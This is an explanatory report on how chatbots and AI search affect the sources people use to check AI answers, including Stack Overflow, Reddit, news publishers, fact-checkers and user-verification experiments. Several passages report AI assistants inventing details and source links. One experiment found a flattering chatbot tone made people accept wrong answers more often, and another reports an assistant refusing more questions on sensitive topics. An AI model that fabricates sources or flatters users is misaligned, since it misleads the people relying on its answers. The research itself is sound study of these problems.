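Chatbot-written posts could have concealed a loss of human ones. Ibrahim and Zaki calculated that the share of machine-written posts would have had to grow by 5.1 percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones for an 8.3% fall in human posts to become plausible again. To test this, they ran detection software on 274,411 posts. They compared how the average score changed in the two groups, rather than labeling individual posts as human or machine, so that a detector's steady bias against certain writers would cancel out.

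The share of machine-written posts grew by 2.1 to 3.4 percentage points more in the advice communities, depending on the language model used to calibrate the detector. All these estimates are below 5.1, although the margin of error extends slightly above it for three of the four models.

On Reddit the answers are in the comments, so comments matter more than posts to someone trying to check a claim. Ibrahim and Zaki scored 223,775 comments with two detectors and found no sign that machine-written ones had increased faster in the advice communities. This evidence is limited because neither detector could reliably recognise comments by two of the four models tested, so people could have pasted in answers from those models undetected. The method also can't measure how much machine-written text the two groups contain.

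*Machines in the Crowd* (La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli, 2025) estimated how much of the text in 51 popular Reddit communities was machine-written between 2022 and 2024. The share was small overall, though it reached 9% in some communities in some months. In the community for science questions, it peaked at 6.3% of comments in July 2023. The estimates include only longer texts that the detector rated as almost certainly machine-written, so the true figures are probably higher. People probably wrote most Reddit answers in those years, but there is no comparable estimate for 2026.

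### More comments where AI Overviews can cite Reddit

AI Overviews often draw on Reddit, and they could either replace visits to its discussions or lead people to them. To compare the two effects, *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang, Cui and Zhang, 2026) compares Reddit's general communities with its adult ones, which Google lists in its ordinary results but does not let Overviews cite. The study covers 70,683 general communities and 34,329 adult ones from January 2024 to July 2025. It treats 15 August 2024, when Google extended Overviews to six more countries, as the start of the effect.

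Relative to the adult communities, daily comments in the general ones rose by 12.0% and the number of people commenting rose by 12.4%. The number of new posts showed no clear change. Communities built on opinion and experience gained more than twice as many comments as those built on facts, presumably because a summary can state a fact but is a poor substitute for reading many people's opinions and experiences.

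The 12% figure depends heavily on the adult communities being a fair comparison. Daily comments in the average general community rose about 9%, from 105.4 to 114.5, while those in the average adult community fell about 11%, from 32.3 to 28.8. More than half of the proportional gap therefore comes from the decline in adult communities. If that decline had a cause that didn't affect general communities, the effect of Overviews was smaller than 12%. In Zhang and colleagues' stress test, the result for comments also loses statistical significance if unrelated drift after the launch exceeds 30% of the largest drift before it. The study is good evidence that Overviews did not cause a large loss of discussion, but only moderate evidence that they caused a gain.

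Much of the gain may also have been temporary. Google launched AI Mode, its chat-style search, worldwide in August 2025. By the end of that year, the estimated gain for experience-based communities had shrunk from about 17 comments a day to about 5, which was no better than for fact-based ones.

### Why the two sites diverged

The contrast comes partly from the kinds of questions people ask on each site. A programmer may not need anybody else because she can run a chatbot's code to see whether it works, while a tenant can't test legal advice without risking her home. Pang and colleagues surveyed 217 people and interviewed 11 forum users, who said that they used AI for convenience but still went to forums when questions were complex or ambiguous, or when trust mattered. The researchers recruited many of these people on forums, so the sample probably leaves out those who had stopped going.

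The kind of question people ask can't be the whole explanation. Burtch and colleagues found no decline in Reddit's own programming communities, and Zhang and colleagues found gains even in fact-based ones. Both results fit the idea that people go to Reddit partly for company, but they also fit the simpler explanation that Reddit was easier to use. Stack Overflow's strict rules, such as closing duplicate questions, made asking slow and sometimes humiliating. Ibrahim and Zaki suggest that someone with a borderline question might take it to a chatbot to avoid those rules. Stack Overflow was both stricter and less sociable than Reddit, so comparing the two sites can't separate these explanations.

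Google also sent readers to Reddit while Stack Overflow was losing questions. That may explain part of Reddit's growth in 2024 and 2025, but it can't explain why the advice communities held steady in early 2023, before the licensing deal.

The contrast between Stack Overflow and Reddit shows that people do not always stop asking one another questions once a chatbot can answer them. Stack Overflow had questions whose answers could be tested, a huge archive for models to learn from, and a reputation for turning people away. A forum with only one of these features may lose far fewer questions.

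### The objection that the reasoning has moved

Programmers still solve problems, but their reasoning may have moved to private chats and company wikis. Some of it may have moved to other public places, such as GitHub discussions. Kallel and El Louadi point out that data from a single site can't show whether the reasoning moved or was lost.

This objection is a good answer to the claim that programmers know less than they did. The harm to checking is also limited, because running the code is an independent check. If the program crashes, the programmer has caught the chatbot's error without consulting Stack Overflow.

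But tests catch only the errors that somebody thinks to test for. The history society's program would run without an error message, and its author might never try a date just before an anniversary. A stranger on a forum could point out the problem before it caused trouble, but in a private chat she has to think of it herself.

Privacy also limits what happens after someone catches an error. If a hundred programmers discover that a chatbot recommends a faulty command, and each tells only the chatbot, the next programmer has no way to find out. One clear forum post could have warned them all. It would also let journalists and researchers see that the fault is common, and other companies could use it to improve their models. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note that data from private conversations belong to the company that runs the model. The company may find the fault in its records, if users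 allow it to examine them and somebody looks, but outsiders can't check whether it has.

### Old answers stay readable but go out of date

Stack Overflow gets fewer new questions, but its archive of about 24 million questions and 36 million answers is still free to read. The monthly counts of new questions don't measure how many people read the archive. Anyone can still look up why dividing by 365 gives the wrong age, and that explanation won't go out of date.

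Much programming advice goes out of date because developers rename commands, withdraw features and discover that a once-standard method is insecure. On a busy forum, someone would often add a note under an old answer to warn people using a newer version. Without that note, the answer keeps its hundreds of votes and looks as trustworthy as ever. Programmers discussing Stack Overflow's decline on Slashdot complained that the accepted answer was often no longer the right one, even when the site had more people to update it.

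Only about 5% of the questions now on Stack Overflow date from 2023 or later, and about 0.5% from 2025 or 2026. A reader who looks up a tool that first appeared in 2025 will usually find little or nothing there and will have to rely on the developer's documentation or try the tool out. An older tool that has since changed is more likely to mislead the reader, because there will be a page about it. If a chatbot learned an outdated method from that page, the page will match the chatbot's answer, and it will lack the warning that a programmer might once have added.

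## News publishers and fact-checkers

An answer about current events can go out of date within hours, unlike an old Stack Overflow answer, which can stay correct for years. If the council closed the Ostrey bridge this morning, no chatbot learned about it in training, and the Wikipedia article may not mention it yet. The best check is probably a report in the local newspaper. AI search tools also depend on that report, because they can only retrieve what somebody has published.

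Some newsrooms also test AI systems directly, by asking them about the news and having journalists mark the answers.

News sites have lost a large share of their visits from search, but it is less clear how much of that loss is due to AI. Professional fact-checkers have also lost money, mainly for reasons other than AI.

### Visits from Google Search

The most useful independent figures come from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for thousands of publishers' websites. Its customers are publishers, but it is not in dispute with Google. Traffic from Google Search to over 2,500 news sites in Chartbeat's data fell 33% between November 2024 and November 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%*. The newest figure, from Abu-Fadel's (2026) *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*, is a 40% fall across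 hundreds of publishers between July 2025 and July 2026.

The publisher of that second article, Media Copilot, discloses that an AI system drafts such articles and people edit them. The article applies Pew's 1% figure for clicks on cited sources to all searches, but the figure covers only searches with a summary. The 40% figure comes from Chartbeat's annual playbook for publishers, so anyone relying on it should check it there.

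Small publishers have lost the largest share of their search traffic. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) cites Chartbeat data showing that search referrals fell over the previous two years by 60% for sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily page views, 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for large ones. This matters for checking AI answers because a small local site may be the only one that reports a bridge closure.

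Chartbeat's data looked much more reassuring in 2025. Search Engine Roundtable's *Chartbeat* cites the company's figures for 565 British and American news sites, which got 19% of their traffic from search in July 2025, up from 15.5% in January 2019. But search's share of traffic can hold steady while search visits fall, if visits from social media and other sources fall too. The search figure also includes Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles, so it doesn't contradict the later figures.

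Total visits to news sites, from all sources, have also fallen. *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) cites estimates from the analytics company Similarweb that US traffic to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million visits in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. The estimates cover roughly 100 sites, according to *Axios says AI is breaking the link economy* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The numbers can't be monthly totals for all of those sites, because CNN alone got 48.4 million visits from search in July 2026. They may be averages per site or per day, in which case the percentage could still be right. The CNN figure comes from an analysis by the trade publication Press Gazette, which found that visits to the 50 largest US news sites had fallen 37% since July 2024 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic*).

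Both comparisons start from unusually busy months for news. November 2024 had a US presidential election, and in July 2024 a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Joe Biden left the race. News sites would have lost visitors afterwards even without AI. Chartbeat's 40% figure is harder to explain this way because its comparison starts in July 2025.

AI Overviews alone probably can't account for the 40% either. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, they reduced all clicks from Google to outside sites by about 19% compared with having no Overviews. Google was already showing Overviews in July 2025, so only their growth since then could add to the year's fall. They may reduce clicks more for news sites than for other sites, or more on phones, which the experiment left out. People may also have moved to AI Mode or to chatbots, and Google may have changed how it ranks news. TechCentral.ie's *AI search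 results have publishers on the back foot to maintain audiences* (2026) likewise says it is uncertain how much of the earlier 33% fall is due to AI answers.

Chatbots send few of these readers back. Generative AI tools accounted for 0.4% of visits to the 50 sites in Press Gazette's analysis.

### Figures from publishers in dispute with Google

Publishers and their trade bodies want regulators or courts to restrain Google, so their own figures need more caution. The most dramatic comes from DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*. It told the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). That is the worst case, and it is a fall in the share of a page's appearances in search results that lead to a click, so total visits may have fallen much less.

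Other publishers' figures are less extreme. Ziff Davis, a large publisher, reported that its organic Google referrals fell by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*), which is close to Chartbeat's result. The US trade body Digital Content Next surveyed 19 member companies, including newsrooms and entertainment brands. Their median Google referrals in May and June 2025 were 10% lower than a year earlier (Tobitt, 2025, *UK and US publishers say Google AI is harming website traffic*).

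The most detailed study from an interested party comes from the UK's Association of Online Publishers (AOP), which paid a consultancy to analyse six months of traffic to 147 domains owned by eight publishing groups. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, writes that organic Google referrals fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. They fell by about 5% for news publishers and by 18% for consumer and business publishers. The AOP published these findings in July 2026, when the data were a year old.

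The "halve" in the title assumes that traffic will fall another 7.1% every quarter until the third quarter of 2027. Nine such falls would leave 0.929⁹, or about 52%, of the original traffic. The arithmetic is correct, but one change between two quarters is a weak basis for a forecast. Visits to sports pages rose by 37% and to travel pages by 22%, which looks more like a seasonal effect of spring than an effect of AI. A comparison with the same months of 2024 would have removed much of the seasonal change.

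Referrals to how-to guides fell by more than 20% and to technology pages by 28%, while referrals to opinion pieces rose by 4% and to pages about news by 2%. A summary can replace a how-to guide more easily than an opinion piece. Reeves also suggests that referrals to news didn't fall because Google restricts Overviews on it, which is consistent with the low rate of Overviews that Xu and colleagues found for trending searches.

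Fewer visits usually mean less income for publishers. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least 50.6% of the pages that AI Overviews cited, and readers who stop at the summary don't see those ads. If the Ostrey newspaper then lets a reporter go, there may be no one to report the next bridge closure, which would leave both the chatbot and anyone checking its answer without a source. Flynn and Fischer write that the fall in traffic is driving layoffs and consolidation. That is plausible, but traffic counts don't measure how much original reporting has disappeared.

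### An audit of four AI assistants by public broadcasters

One of the largest tests of AI systems by newsrooms is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a joint study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news.

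Journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the AI assistants' answers, according to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*. That figure includes sourcing problems as well as inaccuracies. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions, appeared in 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information, appeared in 20%. So a quarter of all answers had a significant issue but no major accuracy problem, and at least 6% had serious problems with both sourcing and accuracy. The journalists also judged whether an answer separated opinion from fact and gave enough context.

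Bad sourcing makes an answer harder to check, even when the answer is true. A companion toolkit from the BBC/EBU lists sourcing errors including invented links, sources that readers can't easily open, and credit to the wrong outlet for a syndicated story. A reader who tries to check an answer with these errors will waste time or end up at the wrong page.

Gemini did worst of the four assistants, with significant issues in 76% of its answers, largely because of problems with its sourcing, according to the EBU (2025). If all four gave the same number of answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

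The broadcasters had a stake in the results, since AI assistants use their journalism and compete for their audiences. But they knew what their own reports contained, which an outside reviewer might not. All their questions were about news and current affairs, so the percentages don't apply to AI answers in general.

The EBU reports some improvement since an earlier BBC study, but warns against directly comparing that study's results with those from all 22 broadcasters. No repeat of the audit seems to have been published in 2026. The companies have replaced their models since the audit, so its rates describe the assistants of 2025 and could be badly out of date.

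Smaller newsrooms also test chatbots. Hibrid.info, a fact-checking site in Kosovo, gave identical prompts to ChatGPT, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek and the Russian assistant Alice. Jacobson (2026) reports in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* that ChatGPT and DeepSeek were the most accurate, while Alice refused more questions, especially on sensitive topics. The answers also varied with the user's location, which a single user would have had trouble noticing because she sees only her own answers.

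### Fewer fact-checkers and less money

Professional fact-checkers investigate claims that are already circulating, mostly political statements and online rumours. Their work is useful for checking what a chatbot says about an election or a vaccine, but it is unlikely to cover more ordinary subjects, such as a particular bridge.

The number of fact-checking organisations grew quickly for over a decade but has recently begun to fall. A research centre at Duke University keeps the longest-running count.

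| Date | Active fact-checking projects |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 11 |
| 2016 | about 180 |
| 2022 | 424 |
| 2024 (peak) | 464 |
| End of 2025 | 441 |
| June 2026 | 437 |

The 2008 and 2022 figures are from the Duke Reporters' Lab (2023) and the others from Ryan (2026), in *2026 census*. The lab revises its past totals as it discovers more projects, so the older figures are not exactly comparable with the newer ones. The number of projects has fallen by about 6% since 2024. In 2025, ten projects opened and more than 30 stopped publishing, including the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker column, which had run for almost 20 years. The number of fact-checks has also fallen by about 6%, according to Ryan (2025) in *2025 census*.

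Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has probably contributed to the decline in fact-checking. It paid independent organisations to assess posts on its platforms, but in January 2025 it announced that it would end this programme in the United States. It said that fact-checkers were politically biased and that it wanted fewer restrictions on speech, so there is little reason to attribute the decision to AI. Many of the programmes it supports in other countries are still running.

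The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Meta supplied 34.3% of their revenue on average in 2025, down from 45.5% in 2024. The end of USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, also reduced media funding around the world. Of the organisations surveyed, 76% called themselves financially vulnerable or in crisis. In a speech quoted by Jacobson, the network's director, Angie Drobnic Holan, attributed part of the financial strain to AI summaries, alongside the large platforms.

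Most of the fact-checking organisations (62%) said their audience grew in 2025, and only 13.9% said it shrank, whereas one might expect shrinking audiences if AI were taking their readers. The organisations measured this themselves, and much of the growth may have been on social media, since 72.3% named short videos among the best ways to reach new people. Videos can correct a rumour for people who happen to see them, but they are harder to search for than written articles when someone has a specific claim to check.

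Fact-checking organisations also covered fewer subjects. The share that checked claims about climate science fell from 75.2% to 55.5%, and the share that checked historical claims fell from 59.9% to 40.1%. Some of this may be because different organisations answered the survey. The share of respondents with more than 30 employees nearly doubled in a year when more organisations cut staff than added them, which is hard to explain if the same organisations replied both times.

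Fact-checkers increasingly use AI, and 77.4% of those surveyed use it for research or gathering information. Their conclusions can still be correct, and the network requires them to document their sources. But if they take a fact from a chatbot without tracing it to its source, that fact can't serve as an independent check on the chatbot.

### Fact-check labels and the World Factbook

Google used to show a label under some search results that gave a claim and a fact-checker's verdict on it. In June 2025 it told website owners that it would stop showing these labels, along with several other features that it said people seldom used. The fact-checks remain online, but people now have to open the article to see the verdict, and they open articles less often when an AI Overview appears.

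The CIA closed its World Factbook, a free reference on the world's countries, in February 2026. It gave no reason in its farewell notice, and there is no good evidence that AI played a part. Readers can still get most of the Factbook's figures, such as populations and borders, from the United Nations, the World Bank or national statistics offices. They mainly lose the convenience of having all of this in one place. Old copies survive but will become less accurate every year, and a chatbot trained on them may repeat outdated figures that readers can no longer check against a current edition.

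### Paywalls and blocked crawlers

A newspaper can use a paywall or block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, and the two affect checking differently. A paywall stops readers who have not paid. A crawler block is usually a request, written in a text file, that a named crawler not visit the site. Some crawlers collect text for training, and others fetch pages to answer a user's question.

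By late 2023, 48% of major news sites in ten countries were blocking OpenAI's crawlers, according to Reuters Institute research cited by Abu-Fadel. Blocking the crawlers that fetch pages makes a site less likely to appear in AI answers. The figure is three years old and doesn't show how many of those sites block other companies' crawlers.

Suppose the Ostrey newspaper has no paywall but blocks every AI crawler. The chatbot may miss this morning's closure, but a resident who doubts its answer can open the report and find the error. If the paper instead charges readers but licenses its articles to an AI company, the chatbot is more likely to be right, but residents without a subscription can't check the article when the chatbot misreads it. This second arrangement is becoming more common. About 400 publishers take part in Google's News AI licensing pilot, including the *Washington Post* and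 the *Financial Times*, which both charge readers.

Fact-checkers' work remains unusually easy to access. In the network's survey, 96.4% had no paywall on any fact-check. Only 14.6% said they blocked AI crawlers, and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did. This access has not earned them much money from AI companies, since only 2.9% had a formal agreement with one.

### What regulators have required of Google

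Blocking crawlers did little to keep publishers' articles out of AI Overviews, because Google builds the overviews from the same index as its ordinary search results. Publishers complained that they had to either let Google use their articles in the summaries or lose visibility in search.

On 3 June 2026 the CMA ordered Google to let UK publishers keep their content out of AI features such as Overviews. Stan (2026) notes in *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* that publishers can opt out without losing their place in the ordinary results, and that Google planned to offer the controls worldwide. Publishers can also stop Google from using their content to fine-tune its models (adjust them after their main training). Google has until early March 2027 to comply in full, but it has already introduced an opt-out for Overviews and AI Mode.

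The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also requires clear and accurate attribution and an easy way to reach the original page. This may help readers more than the opt-out does. If the Ostrey newspaper opts out, its report becomes a more independent check on the Overview, but the Overview has to use other pages and may keep showing the bridge as open.

In December 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Google had imposed unfair terms on publishers or failed to pay them properly, DW reported. The Commission has not reached a decision and has no legal deadline. Fines can reach 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue. By September 2026 the Commission was asking publishers whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out, according to The News International's *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026). Five French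 publishing groups added a complaint in late October, three months after AI Overviews launched in France. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, notes that their public statement gives no traffic figures.

The Commission did act against Google Search in July 2026, but in a separate case about Google favouring its own services, such as flight and shopping comparisons. Rijo (2026) notes in *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* that the finding did not cover AI Overviews.

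Google says the total clicks it sends to websites are relatively stable, and Fox told the BBC that "the web is thriving". A US federal judge has also dismissed antitrust claims against Google by the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media. Outsiders still can't check Google's totals. The CMA's order may help because it requires Google to give publishers detailed figures on how people use their content in AI features. Google must also publish compliance reports with supporting data, every six months in the first year.

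## Experiments on who checks a chatbot's answer and whether checking helps

People can still read most of the sources they might use to check an AI answer, including Wikipedia, Stack Overflow's archive and the news. Almost all chatbot users say they check at least some answers, but they open few of the links chatbots give them. In experiments, checking has helped people with some kinds of question but made them more wrong on other kinds.

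### What people say and what they do

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 39 said they never verified its answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they verified some. They most often searched online for more information, reviewed the sources the chatbot gave or looked at what other people had written on the subject. Comparing several chatbots was one of the least common methods. If these reports are accurate, most checking uses sources other than a second AI.

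Survey figures for checking are lower when the question is about clicking links. *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports an Ipsos survey of a representative sample of UK adults. Only 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one media link after seeing an AI answer, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. The survey was published by the Association of Online Publishers, whose members want those clicks. The question also leaves out anyone who would check by opening Wikipedia or running a new search.

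Other surveys suggest much more clicking. Tobitt's *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (2025) describes a US poll for a marketing agency in which 13.3% of people said they clicked a link after every AI Overview and 4.4% said they never did. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which covers 27 countries and territories, 9% of respondents used chatbots for news. A little under half of those users, or 4% of all respondents, said they always or often clicked through to the original story.

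Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to put questions to nine chatbots, such as why leaves change colour in autumn, and judge how accurate the answers were. The researchers recorded how often the students clicked a reference or hovered over it to see a preview. Both rates were highest on ChatGPT, at about 12% for clicks and 22% for previews. The students often accepted an answer without looking at its references, even on Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated the least accurate.

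Twelve students are too few to give a reliable percentage for other people, but the result fits the much larger studies of Google, in which people rarely opened the sources cited in an AI Overview.

The surveys and the recordings differ partly because surveys count people and recordings count answers or links. Someone who asks a chatbot 100 questions a month and checks three of the answers is among the 94.7% who verify some answers. If everyone did the same, the survey would correctly show that nearly everyone checks, and the recordings would correctly show checks on 3% of answers.

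People also misremember what they did, or give the answer that makes them look sensible, as the Reuters Institute warns about its own figures. Counting clicks on a chatbot's links misses most of the checking that people do elsewhere. When Yazan and colleagues recorded the browsing of people checking a chatbot, only about 1% of the non-AI pages those people visited were links the chatbot had supplied.

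In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people said that how much they checked depended on the stakes, their time, their interest and their confidence in the AI. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 38.9% said that an important subject was one of their reasons for double-checking. The students had nothing at stake in what they believed about autumn leaves. People could therefore check rarely on average but still check medical or legal answers carefully.

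Neglect can also be unintentional. Some of the people interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* had stopped paying attention without noticing, and one started checking again only after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

### Six questions and a chatbot that was wrong half the time

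The experiment by Yazan and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on who checks a chatbot's answers. They analysed results from 199 people recruited through Prolific, who each answered six factual multiple-choice questions. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 displayed its answer, with working links, next to each question. Everyone saw three right answers and three wrong ones, and the researchers randomised which questions the chatbot got wrong.

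One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, from a study published in 2001. The chatbot wrongly answered Asian elephants, which passed the test in a more famous study five years later.

Participants could ask the chatbot more questions, press a button that opened Google results without an AI summary, or use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the addresses of the pages they visited. The researchers counted chatbots, AI summaries and Google's AI Mode as AI sources, and everything else as non-AI sources.

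Most participants visited non-AI sources for either every question or none. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited one for every question, 63 never did, and 54 did for only some questions. Fewer participants used AI sources, and 59% never opened one.

On any given question, a little over 60% of participants opened at least one outside page of either kind. People probably check much less in ordinary life. The experiment put a search button on the screen and paid a small bonus, and its participants had agreed to let researchers record their browsing. Most people who started the survey quit after the introduction, which the researchers attribute to the extension.

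Participants were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one, as one would expect if plausible errors look like correct answers. Those who checked every answer spent half their effort on answers that were already right.

Trust in chatbots was the best predictor of checking. People with more trust were less likely to visit other sources, especially non-AI ones. Yazan and colleagues attribute this to existing trust, but they measured trust after the six questions. Someone who checked and found three mistakes might well have reported less trust afterward, so part of the relationship could come from checking lowering trust.

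### Whether visiting more pages helped

The chatbot's answer strongly influenced people's own answers, even though they could use the whole web. The odds of a correct final answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were about eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong.

Yazan and colleagues also estimated how accuracy varied with the number of pages people visited, after adjusting for factors such as trust and confidence. The table shows their estimates as changes in the odds of a correct answer.

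| Chatbot's answer | About two more AI pages | About three more non-AI pages |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% higher | 13% lower |
| Wrong | 12% higher | 8% higher |
| All answers | 22% higher | 3% lower |

Only the 70% and 22% figures are statistically significant. Together, they seem to favour asking a second AI over searching the web. According to the paper's summary, consulting AI sources predicts higher accuracy, but traditional web search does not.

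But the benefit comes mostly from questions the chatbot had already answered correctly. A second AI that agreed would have reassured people who were about to reject a right answer, which helps but doesn't catch errors. When the chatbot was wrong, neither kind of source made a significant difference. The two estimates are almost the same, and both are imprecise. For non-AI pages, the margin of error runs from odds about 18% lower to about 42% higher, so a useful benefit is still possible.

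Another analysis casts doubt on whether the second AI helped at all. The researchers compared people with each other, and also compared each person's six answers. People who used AI sources heavily were more accurate than people who didn't, but a given person was no more accurate on the questions where she used AI sources more than she usually did. If opening those pages had improved her answers, she should have done better on those questions. It seems more likely that people who routinely consult several AI tools are more accurate for some other reason, such as taking more care.

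Yazan and colleagues suggest using other AI tools to check answers as an alternative. Their results only weakly support this, and models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes.

Knowledge of chatbots was more clearly useful. The researchers asked participants how familiar they were with seven terms, such as "hallucination" and "large language model". Those who knew more of the terms did better when the chatbot was wrong, but they did not check more often. They may have been better at judging what they read.

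The chatbot's tone also mattered. About half of the participants got a friendly version that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They checked answers about as often as the other participants, but their odds of accepting a wrong answer were about twice as high. The researchers stress that the effect was statistically significant only for wrong answers. But the estimate for right answers was nearly as large and narrowly missed significance, so friendliness probably makes people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right.

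### Why this experiment may understate the value of checking

The experiment randomised the chatbot's errors but not the checking. Participants decided how many pages to open, and those who found a question confusing may have opened more. Heavy checking would then be associated with wrong answers even if every page had helped a little.

The choice of questions is a bigger problem. The researchers started with a question that chatbots often got wrong because many web pages almost matched it. It asked which investment firm had recently committed a $5 billion fund to India, and the correct answer was none. They then wrote five more questions with similar traps. As the chatbot's wrong answer to each question, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results.

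A participant who searched was therefore likely to find the same wrong answer. For example, the chatbot wrongly named Venezuela as the South American country with the most plant diversity after Brazil. The correct answer was Colombia, but Wikipedia's article on highly biodiverse countries ranked Venezuela higher. Anyone who checked that article would have become more confident in the wrong answer.

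One of the "correct" answers is also debatable. For the question of when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right, the researchers accepted 2009, when France did so. They counted the chatbot's answer of 2000 as wrong, though they acknowledge that Estonia had created a legal basis for internet access that year. A careful person could have read about both countries and still been marked wrong. Participants did worse on this question than on any other.

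These results are a reasonable guide to questions on which good sources conflict or need close reading, but they provide little evidence about simpler checks, such as looking up a bridge's opening date in a county register.

### False news and medical questions

Aslett and colleagues (2024) ran five experiments on whether people could identify false news. According to a summary by Yazan and colleagues, searching online made people 18 to 22% more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. People with weaker digital skills were especially likely to come across unreliable search results.

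One plausible explanation is that people who search for a false story tend to use the story's own words, which lead them to other sites that repeat it. This circular sourcing can happen without AI. A new false story may also spread before anyone has written a correction.

Most chatbot errors are probably easier to check than false news. Nobody is campaigning to convince people that the Ostrey bridge opened in 1931, so a search is less likely to return many pages with the wrong date. A search is more likely to turn up the same error when the chatbot took it from the web, as with the promotional articles about road bikes.

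Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2024) studied medical questions using a chatbot that sometimes expressed uncertainty, and participants could also look for information elsewhere. Yazan and colleagues report that people who had the AI's answers checked other sources much less than people without AI and got fewer questions right. Among those who had the AI, searching the web reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy, but those who searched were still less accurate than the group without AI.

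The comparison between people with and without AI depends on how often the chatbot was wrong, and a more accurate one might have raised scores. The benefit of searching is also uncertain, because participants reported for themselves whether they had searched. Still, the experiment is evidence that an AI answer can lead people to check less as well as misinform them. Searching also looked more helpful here than in the false-news experiments, probably because many reliable medical pages exist, while a false news story may have few reliable pages about it.

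### When checking finds the error

A later experiment by Sunnie Kim and a different group of colleagues (2025) looked at the sources that come with AI answers. Warren and colleagues report that people who checked those sources became better at telling when they could rely on the answer, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Merely displaying the sources made people more confident in their responses, so the links may have misled those who didn't read them.

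The value of an independent source is clearest in a 2024 study by Si and colleagues, in which people judged whether claims were true using either ChatGPT's explanations or passages from Wikipedia. Yazan and colleagues report that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that people worked faster with ChatGPT. But people who had read ChatGPT's explanations did worse when ChatGPT was wrong, which is when they needed a check. The Wikipedia passages could be unhelpful too, but there was no reason to expect them to be wrong about the same claims as ChatGPT.

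These results are fairly consistent. Checking tends to work when a search readily turns up a page with the right answer rather than one that repeats the chatbot's error. The reader must also notice whether the page addresses the same question. For example, a page may correctly give the year elephants passed the mirror test without establishing that they were the first to pass it.

In the experiment with six trick questions, people easily found a page, but it was often wrong or answered a slightly different question. Reading more pages helps only if they are better than the first or different from it. A person who doubts a site can look up what others say about its publisher, which media literacy teachers call lateral reading.

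This also explains why the decline of a source can matter even when most people never use it. If Ostrey's county register closes, a resident who searches will find whatever pages are left, and checking may make her more wrong.

### Confidence scores and other aids

Since people can't tell which answers need checking, designers have tried adding features to show them. Many of these are factuality indicators, such as a confidence score or a list of sources, meant to help users judge whether an answer is true. They have often changed how people feel about an answer, but there is little evidence that they help people catch more errors.

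Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested several confidence displays on 192 people. Each person answered eight difficult medical questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on four of them. The answers came with links, and there was a Google search panel on the page. The researchers divided participants at random into four groups of 48:

- One group saw the chatbot's answer with no information about confidence.
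- Another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer.
- A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and supporting or opposing arguments, each with its own score.
- The last saw the answer with its less certain words shaded red.

Without any confidence information, people accepted about half of the wrong answers and just over four-fifths of the right ones. They were choosing between two options, so they did no better on the wrong answers than by guessing at random.

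None of the displays improved accuracy. The shaded words made people agree with the chatbot more often, in 73% of cases rather than 67%. The diagram reduced checking. Its users scored 0.32 for link clicks and 0.25 for web searches, compared with 0.56 and 0.34 for the group with no display. Villavicencio and colleagues treat these figures as the share of questions on which people clicked or searched, but they are more likely to be average numbers of clicks and searches per question, because the margin of error for one of the paper's click figures extends above 100%.

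The diagram seems to have made people feel that they had already examined the answer. One person who used it said they had not verified anything because the AI tool had summarised "all key information". The scores in the diagram came from the same kind of model that had made the mistakes, and such models are often too confident.

Despite the drop in checking, accuracy was almost the same, at 64.6% with the diagram and 65.7% without it. Perhaps the diagram's information made up for the lost checks, or perhaps the checks had not been finding much. The researchers deliberately chose questions that popular search engines could not readily answer, and one participant who reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right.

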